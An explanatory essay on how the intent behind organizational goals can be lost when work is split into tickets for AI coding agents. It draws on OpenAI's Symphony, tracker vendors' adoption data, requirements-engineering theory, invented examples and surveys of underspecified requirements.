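# The loss of intent when organizational work is split into tickets for AI agents

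## How work reaches AI agents as tickets

An issue tracker is a shared database where an organization records its unfinished work. Each entry, called a ticket, covers one short written unit of work and has a title, a description and a status such as "to do" or "in review". Many tickets also have acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet to count as done. Two well-known trackers are Atlassian's Jira and Linear. Jira began as a bug tracker more than twenty years ago, and software teams have planned their work in tools like it ever since.

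For most of that time, tickets passed from one person to another. Karri Saarinen, Linear's chief executive, describes in the March 2026 essay *Issue tracking is dead* how a product manager scoped the work and engineers picked it up later. An engineer who picked up a ticket with too little detail could ask what it meant. Organizations increasingly give the ticket to an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, until it judges the task finished. People review what comes back, usually one ticket at a time. "Agents are not mind readers," Saarinen writes, so much depends on the short text of the ticket.

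### From a goal to a merged change

At an invented online shop, support staff spend their days every December on the phone with customers who want to know where their parcels are. The managers' goal is to halve the number of those calls by next winter. A product manager acts as planner, the person or AI agent who splits a goal into tickets. The product manager opens an epic, a body of work that will take many tickets, and titles it "Delivery tracking".

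The epic contains user stories, each describing one thing somebody should be able to do. Teams commonly write them in the form "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [benefit]". The shop's first story is "As a customer, I want to see where my parcel is, so that I do not have to phone the shop." A developer splits the story into tasks, one of which is "Show the courier's latest status on the order page". That task's acceptance criteria require the status to appear within two seconds, refresh every ten minutes and fit on a phone screen.

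Whoever takes the task writes the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared body of code. An overseer, meaning the person or AI system who checks the work and can reject it, reads the changed lines and the automated test results, compares both with the ticket, and then merges the change or sends it back. Merging the change closes the task. The team closes a story when all its tasks are closed and an epic when all its stories are closed, and none of these steps requires anyone to count phone calls.

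Teams use these terms differently, and many skip a level. The story template's only place for a reason is the "so that" clause, which is optional. Writers leave it out when the benefit seems obvious, and trackers accept stories without it. A task, one level below a story, usually has no place for a reason.

### Intent, instruction and specification

The intent behind a piece of work consists of the goal of the people who want it, the constraints on reaching that goal, and the reasons for both. The shop's goal is to get fewer calls, and one constraint is that nobody may see a delivery address just by entering an order number. The shop wants fewer calls because callers who wait forty minutes in December cancel their orders, and it cannot afford more support staff. The address rule was adopted after a customer complained two years ago.

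An instruction states what a worker should do, as in "Show the courier's latest status on the order page". A specification describes the result in enough detail for somebody to check it, as the criteria about two seconds, ten minutes and the phone screen do. Both can be clear and correct without stating the intent. Suppose the courier's system reports statuses as codes, and the finished page shows a customer that the parcel is at "EXC-04". The agent has followed the instruction and the page meets all three criteria, but the customer can't understand the status and still phones to ask about the parcel.

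Someone who knew the goal would have translated the code into words. If they also knew the reasons behind it, they might have noticed that most callers ask about late parcels, and put a new delivery date on the page. Knowing the reasons helps a worker handle cases that nobody thought to write down. The example is limited evidence, however, because the words "order page" already imply that a customer will be reading, and a competent programmer, human or not, may well guess that a raw code is no help.

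The companies that sell trackers make the same distinction. Announcing new features for Jira in July 2026, Atlassian wrote that an agent needs the requirements, the relevant architecture, the history of decisions, and the constraints the team already knows, as well as a prompt or a ticket's summary line. It warned that agents without that context "solve the ticket too literally." Atlassian was introducing a product that supplies the context, so the warning is also a sales argument, but it is still notable from a company whose business depends on tickets.

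### How Symphony dispatches a ticket

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of Symphony, an open-source program that connects tickets in Linear to Codex, the company's coding agent. In *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, the Spanish edition of OpenAI's post of 27 April 2026, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) explain why they built Symphony and reproduce most of its specification. Symphony is part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it context and tools and runs its loop.

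Every 30 seconds by default, Symphony fetches the tickets in one Linear project that have an active status, normally "Todo" or "In Progress". It sorts them by priority and then by age, and skips any "Todo" ticket that depends on an unfinished one. It then starts agents until it reaches its limit, by default ten at a time.

Symphony gives each ticket its own workspace, a folder named after the ticket's identifier, and starts the agent only inside it. The team's setup scripts typically copy the code into the folder. The folder remains between runs, so if an agent crashes halfway, its partial work is still there for the next attempt.

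Symphony then builds the prompt from the ticket and a policy file called WORKFLOW.md, which the team keeps alongside its code and which applies to every ticket. The top of the file holds settings, and the rest is a template with gaps for the ticket's details. OpenAI's engineers used theirs to set down the steps for moving a ticket through the team: checking out the code, marking the ticket as in progress, attaching the pull request, moving the ticket to review, and attaching a video. Kotliarskyi and colleagues remark that people had always followed these steps, but nobody had documented them. If a team leaves the template blank, the agent may get a single stock sentence saying that it is working on an issue from Linear.

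Symphony checks the ticket's status after each of the agent's turns and starts another if the ticket is still active, up to a default maximum of twenty turns. If the agent is silent for five minutes, Symphony stops it and schedules a new attempt. After a failure, Symphony waits 10 seconds before retrying and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes. If a person closes the ticket, Symphony stops the work.

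An agent's questions fit poorly into this loop because the specification doesn't allow a run to wait indefinitely for a human answer. Each team chooses whether to pass the question to an operator, resolve it automatically or fail the run. In the specification's example of a high-trust setup, a request for human input counts as a hard failure. The agent can also comment on the ticket, so a team could have it post its question there and move the ticket to a status that waits for a person. Someone would have to think to add that instruction to the workflow file.

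A successful run often ends with the ticket at a status like "Human Review" rather than "Done". The agent links its pull requests to the ticket for review and, in OpenAI's own setup, attaches a video of the new feature running in the real product. OpenAI's product manager and designer can file a feature request and get back the pull requests and video without opening the code.

### What the agent sees and what it could look up

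The specification lists the fields of the ticket record that Symphony makes available to the prompt. The record doesn't include comments, the parent ticket or a description of the project.

| Material | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| The team's workflow file | In the prompt |
| Title, description, labels, priority and blocking tickets | In the prompt, where the template has a place for them |
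| Code and documents in the repository | In the workspace, once the setup scripts have copied them |
| Comments, the parent epic, neighboring tickets | Through an optional tool for querying Linear |
| Chat threads and company documents | Through whatever other tools the team connects |
| Conversations that nobody wrote down | Not at all, unless the agent can ask |

In the shop's case, the aim of halving the calls is recorded in the epic. An agent that received the courier-status task through Symphony would therefore start without any mention of phone calls, unless someone had copied the aim into the task's description. It could find the epic with one query, provided the team had switched on the lookup tool and something prompted the agent to use it. So a ticket's purpose may be missing from the prompt but retrievable within seconds, though an agent that can retrieve it may not do so.

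### Why OpenAI did it, and what its figure measures

The team moved to tickets to reduce the demands on engineers' attention. Before Symphony, each engineer opened several Codex sessions, handed out tasks, checked on progress and corrected course. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions before they forgot which session was doing what. With tickets as the unit of work, they could stop watching sessions and look only at results.

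Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose by 500% on some teams in the first three weeks. The figure counts changes accepted into the shared code, so it is stronger evidence than a count of proposals. But the engineers do not give the number of teams, their starting level or any results after the third week. A merged pull request can be a new feature or a one-line fix, and a team that splits each change into six gets the same increase. The figure also does not measure whether the changes did what the people who asked for them wanted. It does not isolate the effect of the tickets either, because the team had already rebuilt its repository around agents and invested heavily in automated tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* lists such groundwork among the prerequisites for other adopters.

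The same engineers report that when they moved from steering agents in conversation to assigning whole tickets, they lost the ability to nudge an agent while it worked, and the result was sometimes completely different from what they wanted. They responded by improving the documentation and giving agents more ways to test their own output, such as controlling the running application through a browser. They still used interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and those that call for judgment and experience.

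One of their lessons, however, suggests that tickets can preserve intent. Early versions of Symphony used Codex only to implement the task and hard-coded the rest of the procedure. The team found this too restrictive and ended up giving agents objectives, as a good manager would with staff, along with the tools and context to pursue them. Its tickets can also be far larger than a single code change, and some ask only for an investigation or a plan. A ticket therefore need not be a narrow instruction, although people disagree about how large it should be.

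### How common the practice is

Symphony is one company's reference design, and OpenAI does not intend to maintain it as a product. Outside developers have still adapted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* mentions a version for Anthropic's Claude Code that takes its work from GitHub's tracker. The broader view comes from Linear and Atlassian, which sell trackers and benefit from the impression that everyone is handing tickets to agents.

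In March 2026, Saarinen reported that more than 75% of Linear's enterprise workspaces had a coding agent installed and that agents had written nearly a quarter of new tickets, so models can now both write tickets and receive them. Installation overstates use, though. *How teams build* (Qi, 2026), Linear's first report on its usage data, found that 30% of engineers had used Linear's AI features in the previous 30 days as of June 2026, up from 12% in January. Engineers spent an average of about one minute per month delegating tickets to agents or starting agent sessions. That average could be low because few engineers delegate or because assigning a ticket takes seconds.

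Output rose much more. Teams with a coding agent connected went from 21 pull requests a week in June 2024 to 65 in June 2026, while teams without one went from 8 to 10. Qi points out that the agent teams were already more productive, so it is fairer to compare each group with its own past. The count also covers pull requests opened, not merged, and Qi notes that opening one doesn't show the value of the change. LinearB's *AI in software development*, which draws on more than 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, reports that 32.7% of AI pull requests merge within 30 days, against 84.4% of those that people write unassisted. LinearB is also a vendor, but this figure is unfavorable to AI.

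Atlassian made assigning tickets to AI agents an ordinary product feature within months. On 25 February 2026, TechInformed reported, the company opened a public test in which Jira users could assign tickets to agents from the same interface they use for colleagues. The feature was generally available by 20 May, according to UC Today's *Why Your Next Jira Assignee Might Not Be Human* (2026). In July Atlassian added the Jira Coding Agent, which takes a well-scoped ticket and returns a pull request, and the Jira Planner, which turns a rough idea into a technical specification. By then customers could also assign tickets to Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. In September Atlassian announced agent loops, which scan the backlog for well-defined tickets that nobody has taken, pass them to the coding agent and open the pull requests. The loops are so far available only to selected customers,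 and they allow a ticket to reach an agent without a person deciding to send it there.

Atlassian has published few figures that show how many tickets reach agents this way. In its August 2026 shareholder letter, the company reported having more than 350,000 customer organizations. It also said that the number of Jira tickets and documents created through its connection for AI tools had nearly quadrupled in a quarter, but did not give the number. In its 2026 survey, 94% of engineering leaders said they used AI, but only 6% said they had the systems to scale it across all of software development. A study that Atlassian ran with DX, its business for measuring engineering work, found that AI use had grown by 65% while the speed of development rose by 15% at most. Agents that take tickets are widely available, and on some teams they write a great deal of code, but organizations that run most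 of their work this way still seem to be the exception.

The pattern is newer outside software. Jira added agents from the design companies Figma and Canva in May 2026, and Atlassian reports that agent automations in its service-desk products, where tickets are requests for help, nearly tripled in six months. Dotson (2026), in *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents*, describes a product manager who asked Atlassian's assistant Rovo for an Instagram-ready video; the agent researched the format and found the tools itself. Most of the evidence on how agents handle written tasks still comes from software, where researchers can study the ticket, altered lines, test results and reviewer's decision for each change. Marketing departments and claims offices keep less detailed records, and findings from software may not apply to them.

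The shop's managers wanted fewer phone calls, but the agent received a line about a courier's status. Several people along the way made sensible decisions about what to write down. The agent may be able to recover what they left out from the code or the tracker, by asking, or by making a good guess about what a shop would want. How much of the work's purpose survives this splitting? When some of it is lost, can the person who approves the pull request tell?

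## When splitting a goal into tasks preserves the goal

The courier-status page will cut the shop's phone calls only if its code works and customers open the order page, understand it, and find the answers they would otherwise have phoned for. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, has an exact account of this dependence. The account is decades older than AI agents, but it applies to them as much as to programmers because it does not depend on who does the tasks.

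### Specification, world and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the account its best-known form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). In their terms, a requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world outside the computer, while a specification describes what the machine must do at the boundary where it meets that world. Getting from one to the other takes domain assumptions, which are facts about the world that must hold if meeting the specification is to achieve the goal. The relation between them fits on one line:

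S, K ⊢ R

In the formula S, K ⊢ R, S is the specification, K is the set of domain assumptions, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means "is enough to prove". If the machine does what S describes and the world is as K describes it, then R must hold. University courses still teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula; one example is *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023). Looking back on her own paper, Zave wrote that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, rather than just the most important thing.

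In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde illustrates the relation with an automatic handbrake. The goal is for the brake to release when the driver wants to set off. A computer can't detect what the driver wants, but it can read the engine's speed, so the specification is to switch the brake control off when that reading goes up. We can prove that this specification meets the goal if we assume four things: the reading matches the real engine's speed, the control signal releases the real brake, the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it exactly when they want to set off.

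On a hot day, however, the air conditioner raises the engine speed while the driver's foot is off the pedal, and the brake releases. A programmer who had the line about readings and signals would find nothing wrong even after testing it thoroughly, because the mistake is in K, which is not in the programmer's instructions.

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which will continue to hold, from hypotheses that are usually true and from what he calls expectations, which are things that people or devices must do but that the software cannot make them do. The driver pressing the pedal is an expectation. Office work depends on many expectations, because somebody has to read the report, open the email or answer the phone.

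### When subgoals add up to the goal

A planner usually writes several tickets for one goal, so the relation has to cover a set. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts start from a goal and keep splitting it until each piece can be the responsibility of a single person, device or program. They call a split a refinement if the subgoals together guarantee the parent goal, given stated assumptions about the world. Robert Darimont and van Lamsweerde built a catalog of such splits in 1996, in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. A later paper by van Lamsweerde, *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, states the conditions for a correct one:

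{SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

{SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false

{every SG except SGᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i from 1 to n

G is the parent goal, SG₁ to SGₙ are the subgoals, and Dom is what the analysts take to be true of the domain. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which is to say that the right side is true in every possible situation where everything on the left is true. The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail".

The first line, completeness, is the condition that preserves the goal. The second, consistency, rules out subgoals that contradict one another or the facts. Without it, an impossible plan would satisfy completeness, because a contradiction entails every statement, including G. The last line, minimality, requires that if any subgoal is removed, the rest no longer guarantee the goal.

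People who rely on intuition can easily think a set of subgoals is complete when it isn't. Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), gives the example of a railway track divided into blocks, with a signal before each. The goal is that a train in one block eventually reaches the next. Two obvious subgoals are that the signal ahead eventually changes to "go" and that a train facing a "go" signal moves on. These are insufficient because neither requires the train to stay in its block until it moves forward, so it might no longer be there when the signal changes. Van Lamsweerde found this missing subgoal, which is the kind people tend to leave unwritten, by comparing the draft with a pattern that researchers had already proved complete.

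Teams can check a refinement with a theorem prover, though van Lamsweerde calls that heavyweight and notes that a failed proof gives no real clue to what is missing. A lighter method is to search for a counterexample, a sequence of events in which every subgoal and every assumption holds and the goal still fails. Teams can do this in a planning meeting by asking whether they could finish all of the tickets and still not get what they wanted.

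Many business goals don't fit the strict form. Halving the shop's calls depends on what thousands of customers do, and no set of tickets entails it without implausibly confident assumptions about them. For goals that nobody can establish in a clear-cut way, requirements engineers speak of subgoals that contribute to the goal "within acceptable limits", and van Lamsweerde concedes that existing methods offer little support for requirements of the form "in at least X% of cases". A planner can only make success likely for such goals. False assumptions do the same damage here but are harder to notice, because some shortfall is normal.

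### An invented example: the declined card

A company, invented for this example, sells accounting software to other firms by monthly subscription. It wants no customer to be cut off over a card failure they would have fixed if told. The planner writes three tickets:

- Retry a declined card three times.
- Email the account address after the last failure.
- Suspend the account on day seven if the payment is still outstanding.

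There is a decent argument that these tasks deliver the goal, because any customer who would fix the card if told keeps their account. If a retry succeeds, the company has its money and the account stays open. If all three fail, the software sends the email, somebody reads it, and the customer, now aware of the problem, fixes the card. On day seven the software finds nothing owing and leaves the account alone.

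In one month the company has 1,000 declines. Retries clear 400 of them and the software emails the other 600 customers. Of these, 360 are firms where nobody reads email sent to the account address, perhaps because it belonged to a bookkeeper who left or someone made it up for the sign-up form. On day seven the software suspends all 360, and they find out when they can't log in.

The code retries three times, the server sends the email to the right address, and the suspension happens on the right day, so every ticket passes. An overseer who compares each pull request with its ticket has no grounds for rejecting any of them. In a composition failure like this one, every ticket meets its own criteria, but the combined work misses the goal behind them.

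The false domain assumption is that somebody at the customer's firm reads the account address. It appears in the argument above as "somebody reads it", but it holds for only 240 of the 600 firms where it was needed. Not all 360 suspensions breach the goal, since some of those firms would have let the subscription lapse anyway. But a single firm that would have paid is enough to break the entailment, and there was probably more than one.

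Suppose the company fixes its address list, so that every email reaches a reader. The tickets then guarantee the goal, but they are no longer minimal. The goal doesn't need the retries, because the email could go out after the first decline. It doesn't need the suspensions either, because without them nobody would be cut off. The planner included the retries to spare 400 customers a pointless email and the suspensions to stop the company from giving its product away, but never wrote down either aim. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 tour allows for this with a looser test, under which a requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. A ticket that seems superfluous may therefore serve an aim that nobody recorded, in which case an agent that deleted it would do harm.

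Consistency can fail too. If another team adds a rule that no account with an open support request may lose access, the two tickets conflict when a customer owes money and has a request open on day seven.

A guarantee can also fail after the work is finished. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (2002) describes a mine pump that must be switched on whenever a flag signals high water. An instruction to switch the pump on when the flag goes up seems to be enough, as long as nothing switches the pump off. If somebody later adds an off switch for another purpose, the mine can flood even though the original instruction hasn't changed. Letier and van Lamsweerde avoid this by not letting a proof rely on anything the specification leaves out. Their complete version also forbids switching the pump off while the flag is up. The card company has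 no such prohibition, so a later ticket to close all accounts with unpaid balances at the end of the month could cut off a customer on day two, after the team had closed the original three tickets as done.

The planner might have caught the unread mailboxes by using a method from van Lamsweerde's work on risk. An obstacle is a condition that, together with the facts of the domain, makes the goal fail. Analysts look for obstacles by assuming the goal has failed and working backwards. His running example is an ambulance that must reach the scene within 14 minutes of a report. A dispatched ambulance might fail to arrive because it breaks down, gets stuck in traffic or gets lost, and it gets lost if the crew doesn't know the area and the satellite navigation isn't working. Analysts continue until they reach causes whose likelihood somebody can estimate, then add countermeasures for the serious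 ones.

For the card company, the chain is short. An email informs a customer only if someone reads it, which requires a mailbox in use. The company could have estimated how many addresses were in use by checking bounced messages or asking a sample of customers. It might then have put a notice inside the accounting software, which somebody at the firm presumably opens. The method is limited because, as van Lamsweerde states, a list of obstacles is complete only relative to what the analysts know about the domain. There is also no settled way of bringing in that knowledge. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field because nobody had systematically pulled together how to use it.

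### Lufthansa Flight 2904

Requirements engineers often cite a landing in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a real case of a failed domain assumption. An Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment, killing one crew member and one passenger. The official accident report, reproduced by the University of Bielefeld (1996), sets out the conditions under which each braking system could operate.

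An airliner must not deploy its ground brakes in the air, so its software has to determine whether the aircraft has landed. It cannot detect this directly, just as the handbrake computer cannot detect what a driver wants. The A320's ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft after touchdown, would rise only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The engines' thrust reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed, regardless of wheel speed.

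The crew had received a warning of wind shear and, as the flight manual instructed, flew the approach faster than usual. They also had a tailwind. The right gear touched down 770 meters past the runway threshold, and the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. In between, the plane would have appeared to anyone watching to have landed, but the conditions for the spoilers and reversers to work did not yet hold. Both systems began to work as soon as the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

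Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident might have resulted from a wrong assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This assumption fails when a tire aquaplanes, riding on a film of water and barely turning. He is right to be cautious, because the accident report shows that at least one other assumption also failed, that a plane on the ground rests its weight on both legs. Only this second assumption mattered for the reversers. The report is also inconsistent about the wheel speed that the brakes depend on. Its narrative gives 72 knots, while its description of the system gives 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates. Speed, wind, water and worn tires also contributed to the accident.

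The Flight 2904 accident therefore can't be attributed solely to one false assumption in an otherwise sound design. But the spoilers and reversers worked as specified, as soon as their conditions were met, and by then the aircraft had used half a mile of runway. More testing of the software against the same conditions would not have shortened the delay.

### How one firm splits its stories

Few teams write tickets with entailment in mind, and researchers have seldom studied how teams split their work. *From Concept to Action* (Ly, Aydemir and Dalpiaz, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from VX Company, a Dutch software firm with about 200 employees, where Ly works. Project managers and developers picked periods of work they considered typical, and the researchers extracted 373 user stories from the tracker, along with the 1,823 tasks that people had created under them. The stories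 covered ten software systems built with three technologies and averaged about five tasks each.

Developers created 54.3% of the tasks, project managers 30.4%, and product owners 0.6%, or about 11 tasks. For 59.5% of the stories, people in a single role, most often developers, created every task. Two roles created the tasks for 33.5% of the stories, and three or more did for 7%. Product owners have the most to do with a story's purpose, since they usually write it and later test the result against the acceptance criteria, but they rarely appear in the record of how the team split it into tasks.

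The exception was a system still in its initial development and subject to security requirements. A single role split only 24.5% of its stories, and testers and architects took part more often. Ly and colleagues suggest that more people were involved because of complexity and quality assurance demands. This is encouraging because it implies that teams can involve more people when they think a mistake would be serious.

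The researchers then labeled how each story had been split. They started with eleven techniques from the literature, such as separating the work by business rule, by type of data, or into a simple version and its complications. Only two of the eleven appeared, and the researchers had to add two labels of their own for tasks that restated part of the requirement.

| What the tasks under a story consisted of | Share of 719 labels | Kind of split |
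|---|---|---|
| Workflow steps, such as build, test and pull request | 62.3% | Operationalization |
| Acceptance criteria | 14.7% | Refinement |
| Technical impact, such as the components affected | 13.5% | Refinement |
| Technical layers | 9.5% | Operationalization |

Ly and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of splitting by what each produces. Refinement divides a requirement into smaller requirements, which are parts of the same kind as the whole. Operationalization turns a requirement into activities, which are not parts of it in this sense. They labeled nearly 72% of the splitting at VX Company as operationalization.

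Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false of the world. When a developer closes "build", "test" and "open pull request", the closed tasks establish only that somebody built, tested and proposed something. The same three tasks would fit a story about parcel tracking or one about declined cards, so they can't guarantee either goal on their own. Any assurance has to come from the parent story and from what the tester compares the result with.

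"Operationalization" has a stricter meaning in the formal literature. Letier and van Lamsweerde use it for deriving exact conditions on a program's operations from a goal and proving that those conditions guarantee the goal. In one of their examples, the goal is that reverse thrust should be enabled when an aircraft's wheels are turning. They derive one rule that requires the software to enable reverse thrust when the wheels turn and another that forbids disabling it while they do. The proof is sound, but the goal it starts from is defined by wheel movement, so it doesn't ensure that reverse thrust is enabled on a runway where the wheels don't turn.

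Splitting by activity may also be a team's safest option, because it keeps the requirement whole. The developer who takes the "build" task builds the whole story, normally with the story open on the screen, and can consult the product owner. Splitting by technical layer divides the requirement itself, since the database work and the screen are useless until both are finished and fit together. Activity tasks become dangerous when they are assigned without the parent story, as they are by default in Symphony.

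Ly and colleagues also give a reason for splitting that is unrelated to coordination. Citing earlier research on developers, they write that user stories are often too abstract for a language model to turn into useful code, and that tasks have a more suitable level of detail. If so, a team that keeps stories whole to preserve their purpose may get worse code.

The study describes one company, and Ly and colleagues do not claim that others work the same way. One person assigned the labels, although the other researchers reviewed a subset. Participants chose the periods that the researchers examined, and may have chosen tidy ones. The most important limitation here is that a tracker records only who entered a task. A developer who entered five tasks alone may have just spent an hour with the product owner and a tester, and the 59.5% would be the same. The figures show how little of the splitting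 was refinement, but they don't measure how often a goal was lost, because the researchers didn't examine whether the finished stories achieved what their writers wanted.

### When leaving things out does no harm

David Parnas argued in 1972 that withholding information from the worker can be good design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, he compared two ways of dividing up a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically.

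The obvious way to divide the program is by processing step, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines. Parnas pointed out that the programmers of all these modules would then have to know how the program stores its lines in memory, and that changing the storage would mean changing every module. In his alternative, one module stores the lines, and only that module depends on how they are stored. The others get characters and words from it through a small set of fixed functions, so a change in storage requires changing only that module. He advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one in its own module.

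This principle, information hiding, underlies much of modern software. A programmer who writes the sorting module without knowing how the data is stored loses nothing they need, and they can't make the module depend on storage details that will later change. A good specification has a similar effect at the boundary between the machine and its environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as giving the programmer enough to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". The work can be divided this way because someone else has already worked out what the environment requires. An agent with a narrow ticket may be in the same position as that programmer.

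A planner can tell whether a ticket omits only details or part of the intent by considering every result that would pass the ticket as written. If all of them would achieve the goal, given assumptions that are true, the missing information was a detail that the worker was better off without. If only some would, the ticket is missing part of the intent, and the planner is relying on the worker to supply it.

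The card company's retry ticket, "retry a declined card three times," leaves the timing open. An agent could space the attempts over nine days and still satisfy the ticket, but the email would then go out on day nine, two days after the suspension. If the ticket included "within three days," nobody else, including the person who writes the email, would need to know the exact schedule.

The email ticket fails the test more seriously. A worker can complete the ticket by sending a message to a dead mailbox, whether or not they also put a notice in the software, and only the notice reaches the customer. The planner could rewrite the ticket to require that somebody able to change the card has acknowledged a warning at least three days before any suspension. An agent could then protect the goal without knowing why the company wanted this. So intent can survive a split without anyone explaining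 it, provided the criteria are strong enough to replace the explanation. The ticket would be longer and harder to check, because verifying an acknowledgment takes more work than verifying that an email left a server.

A capable agent may not need the rewrite. The purpose of an email about a failed payment is easy to infer, so an agent that considered it could propose the notice unprompted. Experiments are needed to establish whether agents do this and how often written requests have such gaps.

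Careful writing can't make this test reliable, because the right answer depends on facts the planner may have wrong. The card company's planner could have applied it to all three tickets and passed them, assuming as everyone did that customers read their email. Parnas's method likewise relies on a designer who knows which decisions to hide. When the designer is wrong, someone carrying out the work has to notice, and to do that they need to know what the work is for. An agent that sees half its test emails bounce can recognize the company's mistake if it knows that customers have to be told, but if its ticket only asks it to send an email, it has already done what was asked.

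## What written requests leave out

The work done from a ticket can disappoint its author even when the author has the facts right, because people often don't write down what they know. Requirements engineers call a request underspecified if something needed to satisfy its author is missing or ambiguous. Researchers were studying this in human teams long before anyone assigned a ticket to an AI agent.

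The shop's courier-status task could be underspecified in several ways:

- **Missing information.** The task doesn't say what the page should show when the courier's system is down.
- **Ambiguous information.** If the shop sends an order in two parcels, "the courier's latest status" could mean one status for each parcel or the most recent status of either.
- **Outdated information.** The task links to technical instructions from a courier that the shop stopped using in September.

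A careful reader may notice that a ticket is ambiguous or missing information just by reading it. But outdated information looks like any other instruction, so a worker can detect it only by comparing it with something outside the ticket.

### What practitioners report

NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") is a series of international surveys that ask people in software organizations what goes wrong with their requirements. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) reports the results of the 2014–15 round, in which 228 people in ten countries completed the questionnaire. The researchers invited one respondent per company, or one per business unit in some large companies. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, then marked any they considered a major cause of project failure.

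| Problem | Respondents who put it in their top five | Of those, how many called it a major cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets: changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract, with several possible readings | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |

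Respondents complained most often about incomplete or hidden requirements, which ranked in the top three for small and large companies, whether agile or plan-driven. Fewer respondents chose moving targets, which make accurate documents outdated, but about half of those who did blamed them for a failure.

The respondents, whom the researchers had invited, gave opinions from memory about whole organizations, so their answers don't show what share of requests had a gap. They most often said that incomplete requirements led to late projects, followed by rework and poor product quality. Lateness and rework suggest that somebody usually found the gap eventually.

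*Req-Space* (2026) still cites this round, alongside a 2018 Project Management Institute survey that covered many industries. Respondents to the 2018 survey could name up to three main causes of project failure in their organizations, and 35% included inaccurate requirements gathering.

A later round of the NaPiRE survey, in 2018, drew 488 responses, which *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering* (Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez, 2020) used to predict which problems a project would face. According to the program of ESEIW (2024), an annual week of software engineering conferences, NaPiRE's organizers redesigned the latest questionnaire around human factors, especially communication, and had finished collecting data by October 2024.

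In *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*, Robiolo, Scott and colleagues (2019) used 398 responses to the 2018 survey to compare what people consider important with what they write down, across eight software qualities such as security and ease of use. Maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the software later, was the quality that the largest number of respondents called important but left out. Of the 228 who said it was particularly important to their project, 123 (54%) did not cover it in their requirements documents. The figure was 51% for reliability and 39% for both performance and security. Only 107 respondents rated safety as important, but 64% of them left it out.

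Qualities like these limit how a team may reach its goal, so they are part of the intent. A developer who has worked on a system for years may know that it has to stay up on the last day of the month, but a worker with only the documents would have to find this out some other way.

### What bug reports and user stories contain

Bug reports are requests to fix something, and researchers have studied them more closely than most tickets. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from the Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla projects and received 466 responses. Developers most wanted the steps that reproduce the problem, a stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed) and a test case. *Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps* (2022) notes in its review of the study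 that these were also the hardest items for reporters to provide.

A catalog of good practice in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists what helps developers in a bug report, from most to least helpful: steps to reproduce, stack traces, test cases, observed behavior, screenshots and expected behavior. Developers presumably rank expected behavior last because they can often guess it. If someone reports that a program crashes when it opens a file, the developer knows the file should open but still needs the file, the program's version and the point at which it crashed.

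Stack traces are useful because they often lead to the faulty code. *SBEST* (2024), a paper on locating faults automatically, cites an analysis of 1,561 bug reports that included logs. In 73% of them, the logs contained the name of at least one class, or unit of code, that developers later changed to fix the bug.

Reporters often leave such details out. *Enhancing Bug Reports for Mobile Apps* (2018) cites an earlier study of open-source Android apps that found steps to reproduce in only about 46% of bug reports, and further details, such as the input that triggered the bug, in about 20%. The researchers in that study had still judged most of the reports to be high quality, so a report can evidently satisfy experienced readers without containing everything on the developers' list.

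A user story can meet a widely used quality standard without its "so that" clause, which gives the reason for the request. In *Improving Agile Requirements* (2016), Lucassen, Dalpiaz and colleagues set out 13 criteria for a good user story and tested defect-checking software on 1,023 stories from 18 companies. They count a story as well formed if it has at least a role and what the person in that role wants. A team could therefore fix every defect the software finds and still have no record of why anyone wanted the work.

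### What expert raters found missing

SWE-bench tests coding agents on real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue's text and the code, and its change has to pass tests that it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check whether the issues were clear enough for the benchmark to be fair (Chowdhury et al., *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

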